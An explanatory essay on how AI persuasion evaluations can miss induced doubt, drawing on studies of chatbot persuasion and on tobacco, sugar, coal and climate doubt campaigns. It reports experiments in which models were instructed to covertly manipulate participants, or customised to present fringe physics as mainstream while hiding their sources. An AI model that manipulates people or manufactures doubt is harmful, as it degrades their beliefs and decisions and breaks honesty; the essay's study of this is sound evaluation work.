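# Measuring whether AI makes people doubt: what persuasion evaluations miss when they track only agreement

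## What persuasion evaluations measure, and what doubt is

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI changes people's views or actions. In the usual experiment, people state an opinion, talk with a chatbot that argues for one side, and then state their opinion again. University groups run these tests, as does the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They usually measure whether people moved towards the position the AI argued for. An AI can also influence people by making them less sure of their existing position without leading them to adopt a new one.

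A person who is 95% sure that a vaccine is safe might talk about it with an AI for fifteen minutes and leave 55% sure. If she had to choose, she would still say the vaccine is safe, but at 55% she may well postpone her vaccination appointment. Companies that wanted to delay action on tobacco or climate change needed little more from the public than this kind of doubt.

### The standard experiment

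Suppose researchers want to know how well an AI can argue against a vaccine. They ask participants to rate a statement, such as "This vaccine is safe", from 0 to 100, then randomly assign them to two groups. One group talks with an AI instructed to argue that the vaccine is unsafe, and the control group talks with an AI about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The AI's effect is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the control group.

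The control group accounts for changes in second ratings that have nothing to do with argument. People forget their first rating, get bored, or think harder. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any difference in their ratings beyond what chance would produce comes from the conversation.

AISI and several universities have used this design in three experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 AI models and more than 700 political issues, which AISI describes in *How do AI models persuade?* Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that the average shift in the largest experiment was around 10 points, and compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it. The comparison fits a typical participant only if most people moved by similar amounts. The average would also be 10 if one person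 in four fell from 95 to 55 and the other three did not move.

The most demanding recent use of the design compares AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Three of the experiments covered ten positions on UK policy. Participants rated a position on three 0 to 100 questions, and their score was the mean. The software then matched them live with a human persuader, a persuading AI or a control AI that chatted about a neutral topic. They exchanged messages for a median of six turns and 14 minutes, without learning whether their partner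 was human, and then answered the three questions again.

Across the first two experiments, the AI moved people 13.9 points further towards its side than the control conversation did. It beat the elite debaters by 6.0 points, and by 4.1 after they trained with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI. The canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved people 6.9 points further than the control did, and the AI beat them by 5.9.

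Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers held it to the debaters' typing speed and message length. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was nearly unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

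The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control, the AI raised the share of the bonus donated by 21.3 percentage points, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. The researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on policy views had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation.

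All of this tests advocacy. The AI promotes a position, and its score rises as ratings move towards that position. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants to rate their conversation partner, for instance on the strength of its arguments, but the outcomes they describe don't include how firmly people held their views or how far they trusted anyone outside the conversation. That is normal for the field. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve comparisons of AI with human persuaders from seven earlier studies. Ten of the outcomes were attitudes, one was an intention and one was a rate of compliance. None was a rating of certainty or of trust in an outside source, but the meta-analysis took only one outcome from each comparison, so the pooled studies may have collected such ratings.

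### Agreement, credence, certainty, doubt and source trust

The woman with the appointment could answer several different questions about her vaccine, and the answers need not move together.

Her *agreement* is her rating of how far she accepts a claim or supports a policy, usually from 0 to 100. Her *credence* is the probability she gives to a claim being true, which in her case went from 95% to 55%. The two can look identical on a screen. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave 304 Americans the same slider for both, which recorded the probability that a factual claim was true in some trials and the extent of agreement with an opinion in others. But her support for free vaccination might stay at 90 out of 100 after the conversation while her credence that this vaccine is safe drops by 40 points. And people can support or oppose a policy position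 of the kind Hackenburg and colleagues used to some degree, but it has no probability of being true.

Because credences are probabilities, they also follow rules of arithmetic that agreement ratings do not. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 55% means odds of about 1.2 to 1. For someone who updates strictly by the rules of probability, falling from 95% to 55% takes evidence that is about 15 times as likely if the vaccine is unsafe as if it is safe. More evidence of the same strength would take her from 55% to about 7%. Measured by the evidence required, then, the fall to 55% is roughly half of the way to a firm belief that the vaccine is dangerous, even though she still thinks it is slightly more likely to be safe than not.

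*Certainty* is how firmly she holds her credence or opinion, and researchers have to ask about it separately. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), the psychologist Zakary Tormala defines it as a subjective sense of confidence or conviction about an attitude, and says it can be independent of the attitude itself. For example, most people give a coin a credence of exactly 50% of landing heads and are entirely certain of that number. Conversely, the woman could leave her conversation still saying 95% but no longer willing to defend the figure, so that the next alarming headline would shift it.

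A few AI studies have begun to measure doubt separately from agreement. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) object that most research treats persuasion as a single end point. They had 770 Italians talk with an AI once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how strong they found their own initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views. The first rating is close to a measure of certainty but not the same, since people can decide their arguments are weak and remain just as convinced. Participants gave both ratings only after the conversation, so the first session has no baseline.

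*Doubt* here means that a person's credence falls towards even odds, or that they become less certain, without adopting a rival claim. The drop from 95% to 55% is doubt of the first kind. A drop from 95% to 20% would be conversion, because she would then think the vaccine was probably unsafe. Doubt in this sense isn't necessarily bad. A man who goes from 95% sure that the vaccine is dangerous to 55% has also come to doubt, which is an improvement if the vaccine is safe.

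*Source trust* is how accurate and honest a person expects a named source, such as doctors or a newspaper, to be. The woman might keep her 95% for this vaccine but come to think that her doctor repeats whatever the manufacturers say. Asking her about the vaccine would not reveal this loss of trust. It would show up later, when she is offered a different vaccine or decides not to collect a prescription.

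*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) comes close to measuring this. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier, and about a panel of experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. Participants said whether they approved the budget and rated their confidence in the expert evaluation from 0 to 100. Then they talked with an AI that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was instructed not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, so it only supplied counterarguments. After the conversation, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

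Those are large numbers for an assistant that never told anyone what to do, but every version of the assistant argued against the experts, so there was no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. The experiment also measured confidence in one evaluation, which is narrower than trust in experts. And because the researchers wrote the scenario so that neither side was right, the results cannot show whether the participants' doubts harmed them.

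### What a rating of 50 means

Doubt moves ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they are hardest to interpret. A rating of 50 on "This vaccine is safe" can come from someone who has weighed the evidence and finds it evenly balanced, someone who has no idea, or someone who does not care.

The best direct evidence on what people mean by a middle answer comes from asking them. *Middle alternatives revisited*, by Sturgis, Roberts and Smith, reports a 2008 face-to-face survey in Britain that asked each of 3,113 people about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Interviewers then asked anyone who chose the middle answer ("neither agree nor disagree", or its equivalent) whether they had an opinion that was right in the middle or no real opinion. Only 16%, 13% and 25% on the three topics said that their view was truly in the middle, and most said they had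 no real opinion. In a second survey, the researchers printed "don't know" on the answer card, and just as many people as before chose the middle. People with more interest in politics or science were, if anything, more likely to choose the middle when they didn't know, perhaps because they felt they ought to have a view.

The researchers chose these obscure topics because they wanted plenty of people without opinions, and their scale had five labelled points instead of a hundred. The problem is probably smaller on better-known subjects. *Neither agree nor disagree* (Kankaraš and Capecchi, 2024) compared personality questionnaires with and without a middle option and concluded that most respondents use the middle properly, while a minority use it to avoid answering, especially on sensitive questions. But people know a good deal about their own personalities. They know less about vaccine safety,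 though more than they know about nanotechnology, and a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may make vaccine safety more like an obscure topic to them.

Probability scales have a similar problem, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they don't know. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether the number was a good estimate or whether they did not know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. The probabilities given by people who said they did not know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, which suggests that many were not really estimates.

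In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly gave 5,366 Dutch adults either a blank box or a line marked from 0% to 100%. The line produced fewer answers of 50%, and its answers matched people's health and behaviour at least as well. Most AI experiments already use a similar line. But the paper also describes earlier work suggesting that people who would have written "50" for "no idea" in a blank box will pick almost any number when they see a line, so the woman's 55 could also mean "no idea".

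Wu and colleagues removed the midpoint from their slider, so people could not choose 50. Everyone had to take a side, and a person in complete doubt had to report either 49 or 51.

### What a test of conversion can miss

A test built to detect conversion may miss harm that an AI does by lowering people's confidence in a true claim, or their trust in those who know. One objection is that the standard experiment uses a continuous scale, so it can record a loss of confidence even when nobody changes sides. If the woman goes from 95 to 55, the data contain a shift of 40 points, several times the average effect in the large studies.

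The reply is correct but incomplete. A researcher who keeps the full scale can find people like her. Wu and colleagues would score her fall as zero on their measure of switching sides and as 40 on their measure of movement towards the AI's position. In their data, 9.0% of all answers weakened in this way without changing sides, while 21.0% switched to the AI's side.

So the claim that persuasion evaluations miss doubt is too strong. Some designs will miss her 40-point fall, such as a study that counts only people who cross the midpoint, or one that asks about support for a vaccination programme when the damage was to her belief in the vaccine or her trust in her doctor. Other designs record the fall but cannot show what caused it. She may have learned of a real side effect that her doctor forgot to mention, or she may have met 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, been unable to check any of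 them, and given up on finding out what was true. Her slider rating falls from 95 to 55 in both cases, but only in the second has the AI clearly done her a disservice.

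## How industries manufactured doubt, and what they wanted from it

For about half a century, American cigarette companies tried to make smokers give up on finding out whether cigarettes caused lung cancer. Even if smokers knew that some doctors blamed cigarettes, the companies wanted them to think the question was still open and keep smoking. This is manufactured doubt, which means deliberately spreading doubt about a well-supported finding to protect an interest. Historians can trace the campaign closely because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their internal papers.

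### Three kinds of ignorance

Agnotology is the study of how people produce and maintain ignorance. The historian of science Robert Proctor argues for the field in the opening chapter of Proctor and Schiebinger's *Agnotology* (2008), where he sorts ignorance into three kinds and admits that the division is somewhat arbitrary.

Native ignorance is the starting state, such as what a child has not yet learned or science has not yet discovered. It gives scientists something to work on. Ignorance can also result from selective attention, because looking in one place means neglecting another. Proctor's example comes from his co-editor Londa Schiebinger. European ships brought home quinine and the potato from the colonies, but not the plants that women there used to prevent or end pregnancies. European governments wanted larger populations and had no use for such plants, and perhaps nobody decided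 to suppress the knowledge. Finally, people can deliberately create ignorance and maintain it as part of a plan.

People who don't know that smoking causes cancer would give a pollster the same answer whatever the reason for their ignorance. A survey can count them, but finding out whether anyone deliberately kept them ignorant takes other evidence, such as a company's letters.

### The cigarette companies' campaign

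Americans smoked about 49 cigarettes per person per year in 1900 and over 3,000 by 1950. By then lung cancer, once almost unknown as a cause of death, was killing more men than cancer of the prostate, colon or stomach. The historian Allan Brandt described what happened next when he testified for the US government in a lawsuit against the tobacco companies (Brandt, in *Written Direct*). Several research teams found that smoking was far more common among lung cancer patients than among other people. In December 1953, the researcher Ernst Wynder reported that 58% of the mice whose backs he painted with cigarette tar developed cancerous tumours. Magazines covered the findings, and the companies' sales and share prices fell.

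The president of American Tobacco invited the heads of the other large tobacco companies to meet at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December 1953. Only Liggett declined. The group had not met since 1939, when a court convicted the companies of fixing prices. They hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, whose founder, John Hill, doubted that people would believe an industry that simply called the harm from smoking "unproven". The executives had wanted a committee for public information, but Hill persuaded them to set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee instead.

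Hill reasoned, as Brandt explains in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, that everyone knows advertising is self-interested, while science has a reputation for being disinterested. His firm rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety as shortsighted. Its staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, or who favoured some other cause. According to TobaccoTactics' *Hill & Knowlton*, Hill wanted the industry to create and publicise a major scientific controversy. In a memo of 24 December, which PBS's *A Council of War* quotes, his staff regretted that there was no way to "stop people from being interested in their health".

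The committee introduced itself in January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in 448 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million people. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reproduces the advertisement's main claims. The companies wrote that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities did not agree on the cause, and that there was no proof that smoking was one. They added that many scientists questioned the statistics linking smoking to the disease, and that these statistics could apply equally well to many other aspects of modern life.

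These claims affect different beliefs. The lack of proof and the other possible causes affect how confident the reader is that smoking causes cancer. The supposed disagreement among authorities affects what she thinks experts believe, which may matter more if she cannot judge the studies herself. The companies also stated their own belief that cigarettes were "not injurious to health", but the argument works even on a reader who doesn't share that belief, as long as she thinks the matter is unsettled. They were also careful about how they described the scientists. Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science* describes a draft in which the editors removed the word "unquestioned" from a reference to the "unquestioned professional standing" of the researchers who had found the link.

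In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that the tobacco companies had falsely denied and distorted the harms of smoking for decades. She also found that scientists had not reached a consensus before 1964, when the US Surgeon General published a report on smoking. Brandt puts the consensus earlier, during the 1950s. By either date, the Frank Statement's claim that the authorities disagreed was at least arguable when it appeared in January 1954, but the same claim was badly false ten years later. Kessler still counted the 1950s campaign as deceitful, because the companies acknowledged in internal papers the link that they were denying in public. The wording of a message is therefore not enough to distinguish manufactured doubt from honest dissent.

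The committee's research avoided cigarettes. In 1959 its scientific director listed its fields as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The industry spent over $300 million on this research in about forty years and publicised the sum so that people would notice that so much money had not produced proof of harm. Meanwhile, the companies' own chemists were studying cigarette smoke. By 1959, Alan Rodgman of R. J. Reynolds had identified about thirty hydrocarbons of one type in the smoke, eight of which caused skin cancer in mice.

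The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, sent a newsletter to hundreds of thousands of doctors. Proctor lists headlines including "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men" and "28 Reasons for Doubting Cigarette-Cancer Link". At various times the newsletter blamed viruses, genes, city air and keeping birds. Each explanation gave readers another reason to think the question was open, so it didn't matter that together they never formed a rival theory. In 1968, a Hill and Knowlton executive advised that the most important type of story was one that "casts doubt in the cause and effect theory", according to ColdType's *Issue 139* (2017).

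Doubt was also worth money to tobacco companies in court. They argued that everyone had always known smoking was dangerous, so smokers had only themselves to blame. They also argued that nobody had proved it was dangerous, so the companies had no duty to warn. The second argument depends on a controversy among scientists, and it works even if no smoker ever doubted the danger.

### The memo that called doubt a product

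The best-known sentence from the campaign, "Doubt is our product," comes from a nine-page proposal of 1969, which called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. Some accounts credit another company, but the document belongs to Brown & Williamson. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces it to that firm's records, where it appears beside a memo from the firm's executive vice president ordering the project. The proposal is unsigned, and SourceWatch calls its suggestion that a marketing manager named Robert Pittman wrote it an educated guess. The confusion about the company may come from a change of ownership. David Michaels, in *Doubt Is Their Product*, credits an executive at Brown & Williamson and mentions that R. J. Reynolds now owns the company.

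In the less often quoted passage that follows, the author wrote that if the company succeeded in establishing a controversy, it would have an opportunity to "put across the real facts about smoking and health". In an adjoining document, the stated aim is to remove the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer from millions of minds. Brown & Williamson's marketers therefore treated doubt as a step toward winning people over to the company's view. The proposal also led to advertisements for Kool cigarettes with text about smoking and disease printed alongside. The company tested them at length on focus groups.

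### Sugar, coal, atrazine and climate

The sugar industry started manufacturing doubt before the tobacco industry, which is better known for it. In 1943 it set up a foundation to pay for research that supported its position, eleven years before the tobacco committee began work. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the tobacco committee then hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. Sugar producers later drew attention away from sugar's part in heart disease by blaming dietary fat, so people could worry about their hearts and still eat sugar.

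*Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019) reviews tobacco, sugar and three other cases, including coal. The disputed harm in coal was black lung, a disease that miners get from breathing coal dust. Coal companies used their greater money and influence in court to avoid compensating many sick miners. They needed to create doubt only in the people who ruled on a miner's claim, since the miner had no reason to doubt that he was ill.

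Syngenta makes the weedkiller atrazine. When a scientist reported that atrazine disrupted the hormones of aquatic animals and became a vocal critic, the company attacked him personally, a tactic Hill had advised the cigarette makers against. This kind of attack targets source trust rather than the data. If it succeeds, people will also discount the scientist's next study.

In the climate case, the Marshall Institute, a think tank founded by Cold War physicists, gave the US government a report that blamed the sun for rising temperatures. The report included charts that supported this claim and left out those that did not, and cabinet members praised it. Some years later, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz explained what a campaign could gain from uncertainty. In a passage that the blog post *doubt is our product* (2007) reproduces, he wrote that voters believed scientists had reached no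 consensus about global warming, and that their views would change if they came to believe scientists had. He therefore advised making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". His theory predicts that people who think experts disagree will not support action, whatever else they know about the climate.

### What each tactic would change

All five groups attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable people to their side, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and tried to influence lawmakers or government agencies. Their audiences were the public, scientists and doctors, officials, and the courts.

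The table lists the main tactics, their audiences, and the change each tactic would produce if it worked. The last column is an inference from how each tactic operates, because companies seldom recorded what people thought afterwards.

| Tactic | Audience | Change if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the design of studies, for instance as "mere statistics" | Mainly scientists, though cigarette makers also used it on the public | Lower credence in the finding |
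| Misrepresent data, or leave out unwelcome results | All four | Lower credence in the finding |
| Suppress incriminating research | All four | Credence that never rises as far as the evidence warrants |
| Blame other causes | All four | Lower credence that this product does the harm |
| Use absolute language, such as "no one yet knows the answers" | All four | Lower certainty, and less perceived agreement among experts |
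| Recruit reputable supporters | All four | Less perceived agreement among experts |
| Press the media to report a controversy | The public | Less perceived agreement among experts |
| Attack scientists personally | The public, scientists and officials | Lower trust in those scientists |
| Pose as a defender of health | The public, officials and courts | Higher trust in the company |
| Promise more research | The public and officials | Less readiness to act now |
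| Influence agencies and laws | Officials | Less readiness to regulate |
| Exploit a claimant's lack of money | Courts | Fewer successful claims, perhaps with no change in belief |

A smoker who is 90% sure that cigarettes cause lung cancer could respond to industry messages in several separate ways. Reading about 28 other possible causes might lower her confidence to 60%. An advertisement that quotes eminent sceptics might leave her at 90% but convince her that half of all doctors disagree. If she hears that cancer researchers are only after publicity, she may keep her view of cigarettes but ignore the same researchers when they warn her about asbestos. The promise of more research might change none of these beliefs but give her a reason to put off quitting until the results come in.

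An evaluation for manufactured doubt has to measure separately how strongly a person believes a claim, what she thinks experts believe, how much she trusts them, and how ready she is to act. Even then, it will cover only some of what industries wanted from doubt, because persuasion experiments usually recruit members of the public, and the coal companies' most valuable audience was a few people deciding compensation claims.

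A tactic doesn't prove deceit by itself. Campaigners with good evidence also exaggerate and invite only their own side to their conferences.

### Experiments on false balance and false dissent

Two sets of experiments have tested whether such messages lower people's estimates of how much experts agree, the effect that both Luntz and the tobacco companies behind the Frank Statement counted on.

In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, participants learned how many experts on a panel took each side of various questions. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side, as they might in a newspaper article that tries to be balanced. The comments added nothing about the numbers, but people who read them thought the experts agreed less, and they distinguished lopsided panels from divided ones less clearly. They were also less likely to think that the experts on a lopsided panel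 agreed enough to guide government policy. Journalists can therefore produce this effect without lying or wanting to mislead anyone, and readers don't correct for it even when they have the full count.

In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested the effect of a real campaign petition, supposedly signed by more than 31,000 people with science degrees, which denies that humans are disrupting the climate. Over 2,000 Americans estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, read some material, and estimated again. People who read only that 97% agree raised their estimates by about 20 points, while people who saw only the petition lowered theirs by about 9. Those who saw the 97% figure and then the petition ended up within a point of where they had started. When a warning about misleading tactics came between the two, people kept part of the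 gain, about 6.5 points with a general warning and about 13 with one that explained what was wrong with the petition.

The group that saw both messages is the most instructive for designing evaluations. Their ratings barely moved, so comparing them before and after would suggest that the petition had no effect. Only a comparison with the group that saw the true figure alone shows that the petition wiped out a gain of 20 points. Doubt can take the form of failing to learn something, and a test will miss it if no one in the experiment has the chance to learn.

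Both experiments measured what people thought soon after reading a short text. They do not show how long the effect lasts outside the laboratory, or whether anyone who underestimated the consensus went on to act differently.

### How much the campaigns achieved

The effect of decades of such messages on a whole country is much harder to determine. Proctor thinks the cigarette makers kept many people ignorant for a time. He cites a 1966 Harris poll, taken two years after the Surgeon General's report, in which fewer than half of American adults called smoking a "major" cause of lung cancer. In another survey that year, only 46% said there was any way at all to prevent a person from getting lung cancer.

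The polls show that many people did not know, but not why. Some may have been ignorant in Proctor's native sense, having never come across the research, and others may have preferred not to believe it because they smoked. No poll could measure what Americans would have believed if the companies had kept quiet. The question about prevention is also a poor measure, because someone could be sure that smoking causes most lung cancer and still doubt that anything reliably prevents it.

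In May 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, sent its president a mixed assessment of the industry's strategy over the previous twenty years. He described a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to a US court's findings quoted by SourceWatch. Panzer wrote that the strategy had helped win important battles, but in the pages of the memo shown in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, he also complained that the industry's position in public opinion had deteriorated and would keep getting worse. The memo is weak evidence that the strategy failed, because Panzer was recommending a new campaign and had a reason to make the old one look inadequate.

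A campaign meant to delay a change in opinion can also succeed while opinion turns against the industry. Suppose the share of smokers who accepted the link with cancer would have risen from 40% to 80% in ten years without the campaign, but rose only to 60% with it. Panzer would have seen public opinion moving steadily against the industry, although the campaign had prevented half of the change.

The Tobacco Institute did plan to measure its influence. In the autumn of 1967, company heads approved "Project A", which the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Industry Project List appendix* (2015) describes as a test of the Institute's ability to alter public opinion and knowledge about the hazards of smoking. The Institute would run television spots on smoking and health and survey opinion before and after. This is close to a modern persuasion evaluation, but unless the Institute also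 surveyed people who had not seen the spots, the results would have had the same flaw as Panzer's impression. The television networks apparently refused the spots in 1970.

The documents establish intent better than anything else, but only for firms whose papers became public. All five cases rely heavily on material that came out through lawsuits. Industries that nobody sued may have done the same things without leaving records that historians can read.

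### Chatbots built on fringe science

Very little of this record has a documented counterpart in AI so far. In the most relevant study, *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots to make fringe physics look like mainstream science. They customised OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through its ordinary menu, without any retraining. They gave one chatbot ten papers on the fine structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and the other chatbot ten on gravitational waves, all from viXra, an online archive for alternative views. They told each chatbot to treat its papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and writing the instructions took a few hours more.

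Two experts then marked the answers to eleven questions, giving each a score out of 10. The customised chatbots scored between 0 and 2 on every question, and the ordinary GPT-5.1 scored between 6 and 10. The non-physicist authors reported that they could not have told the difference without help.

This is good evidence that one person with a free weekend can make a chatbot misrepresent a science. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't show that anyone's understanding eroded, because no members of the public read the answers. The chatbots also didn't spread doubt the way the cigarette makers did. When asked whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine structure constant, the expert said we don't know yet, while the chatbot said yes. The chatbot expressed false certainty about an open question, which is the opposite of what the Frank Statement did.

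Someone could presumably use the same menu to give a chatbot the opposite instructions, to stress every open question and never commit to a rival theory. Other experiments suggest that a chatbot would do this well. The AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made claims fast enough that it could have covered 28 reasons for doubting a cancer link in a single conversation. The assistant in the flood barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues came closest to the tobacco industry's method because it only raised doubts about the experts, though the case was fictional. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think that anyone would currently come across their fringe chatbots.

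## Checking whether an existing evaluation would register doubt

Suppose someone did build a chatbot that stressed every open question about a vaccine and never took a side. A persuasion evaluation might or might not pick up its effect, depending on what the researchers told the AI to do, what they asked participants, and how they summarised the answers. Five questions cover most of what matters:

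1. Do the researchers ever tell the AI to create doubt? An AI with orders to win people over will argue for a position, and may never try saying that nobody knows.
2. Does a threshold discard partial movement? If only people who change sides count, the woman whose confidence in a vaccine fell from 95 to 55 does not.
3. Do the researchers report how the ratings were distributed, or only an average?
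4. Do they ask about certainty separately? People can keep their old rating and hold it less firmly.
5. Do they ask about trust in sources outside the conversation, such as doctors or newspapers?

Anyone with the raw ratings can redo the analysis without thresholds or averages, but they can't recover answers to questions that participants were never asked.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

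*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments, one per country in each of three domains, that tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In public policy, participants rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum (1,000 dollars or pounds in the US and UK) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they placed themselves on a scale between two invented food supplements. All three answers ran from 0 to 100.

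The researchers then split participants at random into three groups. Two groups talked with Gemini for at least five exchanges while it covertly pushed them towards one side. The researchers had told Gemini to use manipulative tactics with one of these groups, while for the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or make things up. The third group used no AI and turned over cards with arguments favouring one side. Everyone then answered again and got a few chances to act, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

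The researchers used the two ratings to work out whether each person's belief had flipped or strengthened. If the AI or the cards argued against a person's initial view, the researchers looked for a belief flip, which meant crossing 50. If the arguments supported the person's initial view, or the person had started at exactly 50, they looked for strengthening, which meant moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who started at 60, for example, had to reach 80.

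Suppose the AI argues against a policy that two people support, and one person's support falls from 95 to 55 while the other's falls from 55 to 45. If only flips are counted, the first person's 40-point drop counts as no change, while the second person's 10-point drop counts as a flip. The same can happen in a finance exercise where each person divides $1,000 between funds. Someone who moves $400 out of the safe fund, leaving $550 there, has not flipped, but someone who moves $100 and goes from $550 to $450 has.

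The rule for strengthening has similar oddities. It counts a rise from 96 to 98 as strengthening, but not a rise from 60 to 79. And if a person becomes less sure of her view while the AI argues for it, perhaps because its arguments are poor, she falls into the same category as people whose confidence did not change.

The rule for flips was looser in health, where reaching exactly 50 was enough. Someone who went from strongly preferring one supplement to having no preference counted as having switched to the other. In the policy experiments, the same movement would have counted as no change. Both labels are wrong, because this person gave up their original view without adopting the opposite one.

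### The results by domain

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. In the policy experiments, 232 people flipped and 276 did not after talking with the AI that had only the goal, which gives odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 flipped and 379 did not, which gives odds of 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards. The gap looks smaller in percentages, because the 46% of people who flipped with the AI is about one and a half times the 31% who flipped with the cards.

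The table gives all the odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief flip | Told to manipulate | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Belief flip | Given only the goal | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Strengthened belief | Told to manipulate | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
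| Strengthened belief | Given only the goal | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Petition signed (policy) or advice sought | Told to manipulate | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Petition signed (policy) or advice sought | Given only the goal | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Money committed | Told to manipulate | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
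| Money committed | Given only the goal | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

Gemini did best in finance and worst in health. Because the cards were slanted too, the ratios compare Gemini with another attempt at persuasion rather than with no persuasion. The health cards, which were presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. Of the people whose preference they opposed, 46% switched to the other supplement.

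The 0.73 for strengthened belief in health is hard to interpret. When the AI had only the goal and argued for the supplement a person already preferred, half of people moved far enough to count as strengthened, against 58% with the cards. The other half may have not changed, become slightly more confident, or lost confidence in the supplement they liked. A loss of confidence is plausible because participants rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others, but a yes-or-no count cannot show it. For the same reason, the published counts don't show whether the 276 people who did not flip on policy were unmoved or nearly converted.

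### The five questions applied to the study

The AI always had a side to promote, and the researchers never told it to leave people undecided. It may well have raised doubts when they told it to manipulate, because two of the tactics they tracked involve doubt. They also discarded partial movement, and they published counts of people who passed each threshold without the average or spread of the ratings.

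No question was about certainty. The questions about trust covered only AI, for instance whether participants believed AI would improve their lives and whether this chatbot had been balanced. None covered trust in doctors, journalists or financial analysts.

The measures of action can also miss doubt. In the policy experiments, the researchers offered each person a petition that matched her final view, and counted a signature only if it supported the AI's side. Suppose a supporter of facial recognition would have signed a petition in its favour but, after hearing the AI's arguments against it, signs nothing. The results don't record this lost signature, even though losing it would help a campaign against the technology.

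In finance and health, agreeing to talk to a professional adviser about the chosen option counted as commitment to it. A person who agreed because she no longer knew what to think and wanted a second opinion would therefore be counted as persuaded by the AI.

### Doubt in the AI's messages

The researchers covered doubt much better on the AI's side of the conversation. Their list of tactics goes back to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), which separated rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits people's biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse.

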